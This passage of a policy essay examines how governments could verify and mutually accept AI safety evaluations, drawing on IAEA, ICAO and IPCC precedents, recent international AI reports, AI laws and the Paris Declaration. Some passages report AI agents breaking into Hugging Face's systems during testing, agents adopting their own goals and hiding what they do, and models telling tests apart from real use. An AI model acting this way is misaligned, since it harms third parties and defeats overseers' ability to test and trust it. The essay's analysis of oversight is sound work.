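Secrecy does less harm when the measurement method is settled. Governments accept the IAEA's plutonium measurements without seeing each reading, because physicists everywhere agree on how to take them. Experts have no similarly settled method for judging how fast AI is improving AI, so governments have much less reason to accept such a judgement without seeing the evidence.

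### Checking without publishing

The simplest compromise is for Anthropic to show the complete assessment in confidence to another evaluator, or to several governments, under the terms that METR accepted. Drug companies do something similar when they tell every regulator that has to approve a medicine exactly how they make it, but don't publish the details. If the second reader reached the same conclusion, the public would have more reason to believe it without seeing any more of the evidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would help American legislators, but no other country's parliament can compel a company in San Francisco to hand over the report.

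Institutes could observe one another's model tests on secure premises. The developer would keep the model on its own machines, and visitors from two or three institutes would bring a set of secret tasks and pick some at random on the day. They would watch the run, read the transcripts in the room, and leave with only the scores and any notes the developer had cleared.

The visitors would worry that the developer might copy their tasks, so both sides would need to inspect the computer beforehand and wipe it afterwards. They would also worry that the developer might run a weaker model than the one it planned to sell. To guard against that, they could record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later compare this fingerprint with that of the version on the company's servers.

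Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a stricter version of this idea. They developed equipment to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons were designed. Detectors measured the contents of a sealed container, a computer compared the readings with agreed limits, and the inspector saw only a green or red light. The hosts had to be sure that the equipment would not reveal secrets, and the inspectors that nobody had rigged it to show green. The partners built prototypes but never put the system into regular use.

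A program of this kind could run on an AI company's confidential records and report only whether progress had exceeded an agreed rate. It would work badly for a case like Anthropic's, where the estimate lay almost exactly on the threshold and a small change in method could reverse the result. Reporting a range, such as "between 1.5 and 2.8 times", would reveal little more and be much less misleading.

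Companies have already tried a milder form of selective disclosure on data about how people use their models. In an Anthropic pilot, outside researchers, including METR, chose the questions, and a program sorted users' conversations into groups and counted the conversations in each. The researchers saw descriptions of the groups and the totals, but never a conversation. According to Anthropic's account of the method, the program dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts, so that nobody could identify a person from a rare topic. This protects users well, but Anthropic ran the program and reviewed the output before handing it over, so a suspicious government would want a way to check that the sample was fair.

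Evaluators could also publish the finding at once and the evidence later. Training methods that are valuable today may be common knowledge in a year or two, and by then the company would lose little by releasing the full report. The evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report on the first day, so that later readers could confirm that nobody had changed it. The evidence would come too late to affect the original decision, but other experts could check whether the evaluator had interpreted it correctly, and governments would know how far to trust that evaluator's next report.

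## Why would governments and firms accept a shared finding about AI?

Shared findings about drugs and aircraft are worth accepting because nobody can sell either without approval. In most countries, a developer can release an AI model without anyone's permission, and a government that ignores a foreign test of the model faces no immediate consequences. People who want shared findings about AI have therefore proposed other incentives for accepting them. Three well-developed proposals rely on access to chips, access to markets, and letting governments help write the findings.

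### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency with the IAEA's three main jobs. It would set safeguards, check that developers follow them, and spread the benefits of the technology. Governments would build it gradually out of the national institutes, which would first test new models and then agree on common methods. Monitoring and trial inspections of data centres would come last. The IAEA's safeguards also started small, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

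Countries would join because of a second agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its rules for developers. That would be a strong incentive, since nobody can train a leading model without such chips. But it rewards a government only for admitting inspectors, so a country could get its chips and still ignore what the agency found abroad.

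Belfield answers three common objections. One is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas in 1957 they agreed about nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that evaluations will provide the missing evidence. Belfield expected the institutes to begin testing seriously with the models of 2025, and they have since tested many models. But better evidence can't settle every disagreement. For example, the United States opposed a UN scientific panel on AI in February 2026, arguing that the UN was exceeding its mandate.

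Critics also object that software is intangible, but Belfield answers that training it is a physical process. If past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's and draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard for inspectors to miss. However, they would learn how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Belfield concedes that the plan would lose much of its appeal if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train models with far less computing.

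Belfield disputes the objection that the IAEA itself failed, replying that it is remarkably successful according to most assessments. The agency's history in Iraq and Iran supports a more qualified answer, because it has done well where it had access and badly where it didn't.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discussed an "IAEA for AI" also stressed its limits. Besides Belfield's three objections, their concerns were that AI changes faster than institutions can and that private companies lead the field. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even if nobody copies the IAEA, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, shows them plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

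That is a good reason to study the IAEA, but it doesn't give governments a reason to pay for an AI version. Hatz also left out works that didn't make recommendations about AI, so writers who found nothing useful in the comparison are probably underrepresented.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries, much as ICAO audits how well each country supervises aviation. National regulators would oversee the companies, and the international body would check that the regulators enforced a minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

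Governments are usually tempted to leave sanctions to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, after some notice. A government that kept buying from uncertified countries would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

Governments and firms may fear that a rival could use the inspections to steal a developer's secrets. Trager and colleagues answer that local regulators would do the inspecting, so a Chinese official would not need to enter an American laboratory. A country without its own testers could ask the international body to monitor its companies.

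That answer would require other governments to trust the local regulator's findings, and an audit of the regulator's procedures can miss a bad finding. The FAA would presumably have passed such an audit in 2017, when it certified the 737 MAX without understanding the plane's MCAS flight-control software.

The trade ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether a factory used a chatbot to design a chair. If China were uncertified and its manufacturers used Chinese AI widely, the ban could cover a large part of what other countries buy from China. Few governments would give up those imports to enforce a testing standard, and China would know that. A threat to ban only AI services from uncertified countries would be more credible.

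Still, a system that certifies countries would fit shared findings better than one based on chips. Once members had agreed that Japan's regulator was competent, for example, they would already have a reason to accept its test results.

### Who should control the wording?

The third proposal borrows from the IPCC, whose member governments approve the summary of each report. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended two reports, because no single report could be both fast and acceptable to everybody. Governments and scientists would write the first together at the UN over several years, and it would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write the second at least once a year and cover only the risks of the most advanced systems.

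People who object to copying the IPCC usually say that its reports take five to seven years and that governments weaken them. Pouget and colleagues accept both points, which is why they want the second report to stay fast and independent while the slower one wins political support. They advised against a purely scientific process at the UN because they thought it might cover the gravest risks too lightly and would waste the UN's main advantage, which is that every government has a seat.

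Governments nevertheless created something close to the arrangement they advised against. Two international assessments of AI now exist, and scientists control the wording of both.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Scientists whom an elected bureau selects | Researchers under one chair, Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed |
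| What governments may change | Each line of the summary | Nothing, though their nominees comment and may record dissent | Nothing |
| How often it reports | Every five to seven years | Roughly every year | Every year, with extra briefs |
| Subject | Climate change | Advanced general-purpose AI and its risks | Benefits and risks of AI, except military uses |

### The International AI Safety Report

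Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the AI safety summit of November 2023 and gave Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, full editorial control as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to the UK government's notice on procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advise the chair. If they can't agree, the report can note the dissent. The interim version notes an objection from Ireland's nominee that its general tone was too negative.

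An IPCC delegate with the same complaint could have held up the sentence until somebody changed it. The Irish comment left the text alone and let readers judge. But a government with no power over the text can also disown it. The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) stated that it did not represent the views of the governments that had supported it, or even those of its chair.

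The writers also use newer evidence than the IPCC normally would. Much important work on AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals, so they accept other published sources that they consider good enough. They have no special access to companies' confidential data, as Pouget and colleagues note, so they depend on what developers and testers choose to publish.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second full edition of the report. It came out in February 2026, and more than 90 people wrote or advised on it. It warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that good results before release don't reliably predict how a model will perform afterwards. That warning may be more useful than another score to a minister who has just received a reassuring test result.

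### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General proposes the 40 members and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The members review existing research and do not test models themselves. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.

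The panel's members had broad support when the Assembly voted on them in February 2026, but the United States opposed them. The UN recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest. According to the Inquirer, China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour.

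A text that governments negotiated line by line, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, would probably not have won over the United States. The Trump administration had ordered US withdrawal from the IPCC a month earlier, even though the IPCC lets governments negotiate text this way.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works much faster than the IPCC. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

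In September the panel went further and assessed a single incident. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's members concluded that somebody had neglected basic cyber-security, according to a press release about the assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

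The IPCC has no comparable way to publish findings quickly. It could not assess a June flood and publish its conclusions by September, because governments would still be discussing the report's outline. The AI panel released its brief unedited so that world leaders could read it at their annual meeting in New York.

Speed has drawbacks, though. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticized the panel for not explaining how it reached conclusions when members disagreed. Readers learned only that no member endorsed every point. The panel also didn't use calibrated language, so an official couldn't tell a well-supported finding from a tentative one. In February, Britain's delegate had asked the members to agree on working procedures and publish them.

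Tucker and colleagues also asked the panel to disclose more about its funding and its members' interests. The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and it had not published members' declarations of interest. The IPCC also keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this showed outside influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the panel.

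Their best point is that the panel relied heavily on developers' test scores and on forecasts of how fast AI agents are improving, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, alongside the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. If his two reports agree about a model's abilities, both may be based on the same tests, so a government should not count them as two independent confirmations.

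Governments can't edit the panel's findings, but they can close the panel down, and the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it when reviewing its digital agreements in 2027. Scientists who want the work to survive might avoid offending too many member states in the annual report that comes out just before the review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let governments object more openly, through an advisory council that reviewed the annual report and added dissenting footnotes without changing the scientists' text.

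### What the laws require

International reports can persuade a government, but companies respond more readily to legal requirements. Several laws now require large AI developers to produce evidence about their models, so the developers might have reason to want a single evaluation that is accepted in every jurisdiction.

| Rules | What a large developer must do | Could it reuse the work elsewhere? |
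|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assess severe risks and, in most cases, have qualified outsiders test the model | Probably, but each authority decides whether the tests are good enough |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments | Yes, for its own documents; the law does not require an outside test |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Much of the Californian paperwork could probably serve |
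| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 | It could offer the audit as evidence, but no other authority has to accept it |

Companies sign the EU's voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code does not make a foreign institute's finding binding on the AI Office, but a company could offer the same outside tests in Brussels and elsewhere. The code also lets a developer do less new work on a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer can then reuse evidence from the earlier model, but this provision does not cover reusing evidence across countries.

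The AI Act goes further for some products by letting foreign bodies certify "high-risk" systems, such as the AI in certain medical devices, if the EU has an agreement with their country. This is the same kind of mutual recognition that applies to products such as toasters. This provision does not cover the general-purpose models that the institutes test.

SB 53 also lets California designate a federal rule on reporting serious incidents as equivalent to its own, so that a company following the federal rule doesn't have to report separately to the state. The clause shows that an AI law can recognize another government's rules in a few lines, but it covers only incident reporting and US federal rules, not evaluations or foreign rules.

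Audits do not necessarily include evaluations either. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety framework without testing a model, and checking compliance alone does not show whether the framework is any good.

Even where the law has force, AI developers have little reason to supply evidence quickly. A drug company loses sales while it waits for approval, but a general-purpose AI model is already on sale while the European Commission builds a case for ordering its developer to restrict or withdraw it, so delay sets back the regulator.

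Companies have one commercial motive for accepting a shared finding. Belfield expects them to press for common tests because they won't want to supply the same information in a dozen formats or wait while one government after another repeats the same evaluation. If ten institutes took turns testing a model before its release, and each needed two weeks, they would finish after 20 weeks. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would by then manage tasks about 2.4 times as long, and a product that was leading at the start would look old. A company facing that delay would be willing to pay for a single test that all ten accepted.

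But no such queue exists, because nearly all government testing before release is voluntary, and a developer that receives too many requests can refuse some of them. Companies probably won't lobby for governments to recognize each other's tests until several governments have made testing compulsory, so duplicate testing may have to come first, as it did in drug regulation.

The United States is the government most able to impose testing and least in need of foreign results, because it has most of the leading developers and can see their models first. Like American electrical manufacturers under the 1998 agreement with the EU, it would gain little from mutual recognition of test results.

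### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies jointly tried to supply some of the missing commitments by signing a text in Paris. The Dutch government published it as the Paris Declaration, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) call it the Paris Call. The versions differ slightly in wording, in that the French and Dutch ones list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results and the Canadian one does not.

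The lists of signatories differ too, because the text stayed open for new names:

| | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Governments on the Canadian and Dutch lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Governments only on the Dutch list | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies on both lists | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
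| Company only on the Canadian list | Sakana AI |
| Civil society, only on the Canadian list | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and neither did Singapore, which helped to lead all three joint testing exercises.

The developers made only a limited commitment to outside testing. The text that the Government of the Netherlands published commits them to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and says this support should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore keep the terms on which it already lets in testers, and can decline a test it thinks inappropriate.

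The signatories were firmer about publication. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository, which could include test methods and stress test results. They also want the Network to help make results more comparable across regions. If they carry this out, an official in Nairobi could compare British and Japanese results without first working out what each institute had measured.

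However, nobody promised to accept anyone else's finding, and each signatory decides what counts as sensitive. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment four days before it signed, and could do so again without breaking its word. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text was too weak. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

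A signature still has some value because a journalist can ask OpenAI in a year where its standardised findings are. Governments could also give companies a stronger reason to publish these findings by buying models only from those that do. This would make the AI market a little more like the markets for drugs and aircraft, without a new treaty.

### China

China is one of the two countries with the most advanced AI, and Pouget and colleagues considered its inclusion crucial to an assessment's success. They warned that China might have little interest in a report devoted only to dangers, because it wants to build up its own AI industry. After the vote on the UN panel, China's delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building (broadly, helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) as a core issue. China would therefore be more likely to support a shared testing programme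 that included training and computing for poorer countries than one that offered only inspections.

Chinese officials could easily see proposals based on chips, in particular, as a way to keep their country behind. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Belfield would build the new agreement on those controls. He would also have the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project.

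Hatz describes how a similar suspicion ruined the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. A Chinese government that expects to catch up in AI has a similar reason to delay accepting limits.

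China would have to concede less to share measurements than to accept shared limits. Chinese developers release many of their models publicly, so the British or Singaporean institute can test those without Beijing's permission, and a Chinese laboratory can test public American ones. If both sides published their methods, each could check the other's scores on the same downloadable models. They could then find out whether their measurements agree before either had to reveal a secret. They would learn little about the strongest private models this way, but laboratories in rival countries already check each other in much the same way for the IAEA.

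### Could a few countries start alone?

Trager and colleagues recommend considering a start with only a few governments, partly because a small group can agree sooner. The prospect of being left out might also make other governments more willing to negotiate. The ICH, which grew from three founding regions, is a good precedent.

An AI group would begin with less to offer than the ICH, whose founders controlled the markets where drug companies made most of their money. A group of Britain, Canada, France and Japan would have large markets, but none of the four hosts a developer at the level of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The US government has already shown it can ask American companies to keep their newest models from a foreign institute. The group could therefore agree on an excellent test and be unable to run it on the models that matter most.

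Britain, Canada, France and Japan could start with models that the US government doesn't control. Each country has a company among the Paris signatories: Synthesia, Cohere, Mistral and Sakana, respectively. These companies' models are less likely than the strongest American ones to help someone attack a power grid, so they are suitable for practice. The four countries' institutes could each test the same model, publish their margins of error, and agree to accept one another's results for a year. A wrong result would do little harm, and the institutes would learn whose procedures needed work.

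Small groups also cause resentment. Hatz reports that critics fear an AI club would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as they say the nuclear regime did. Kenya's limited control over the Network's exercises suggests that membership alone does not prevent this.

An AI group could reduce the resentment by admitting outsiders on the same terms as members, as the OECD's system for chemical testing does, and by publishing an entrance test on its first day. A country with a competent institute would then know how to join, and the members could not easily invent new conditions for a government they disliked.
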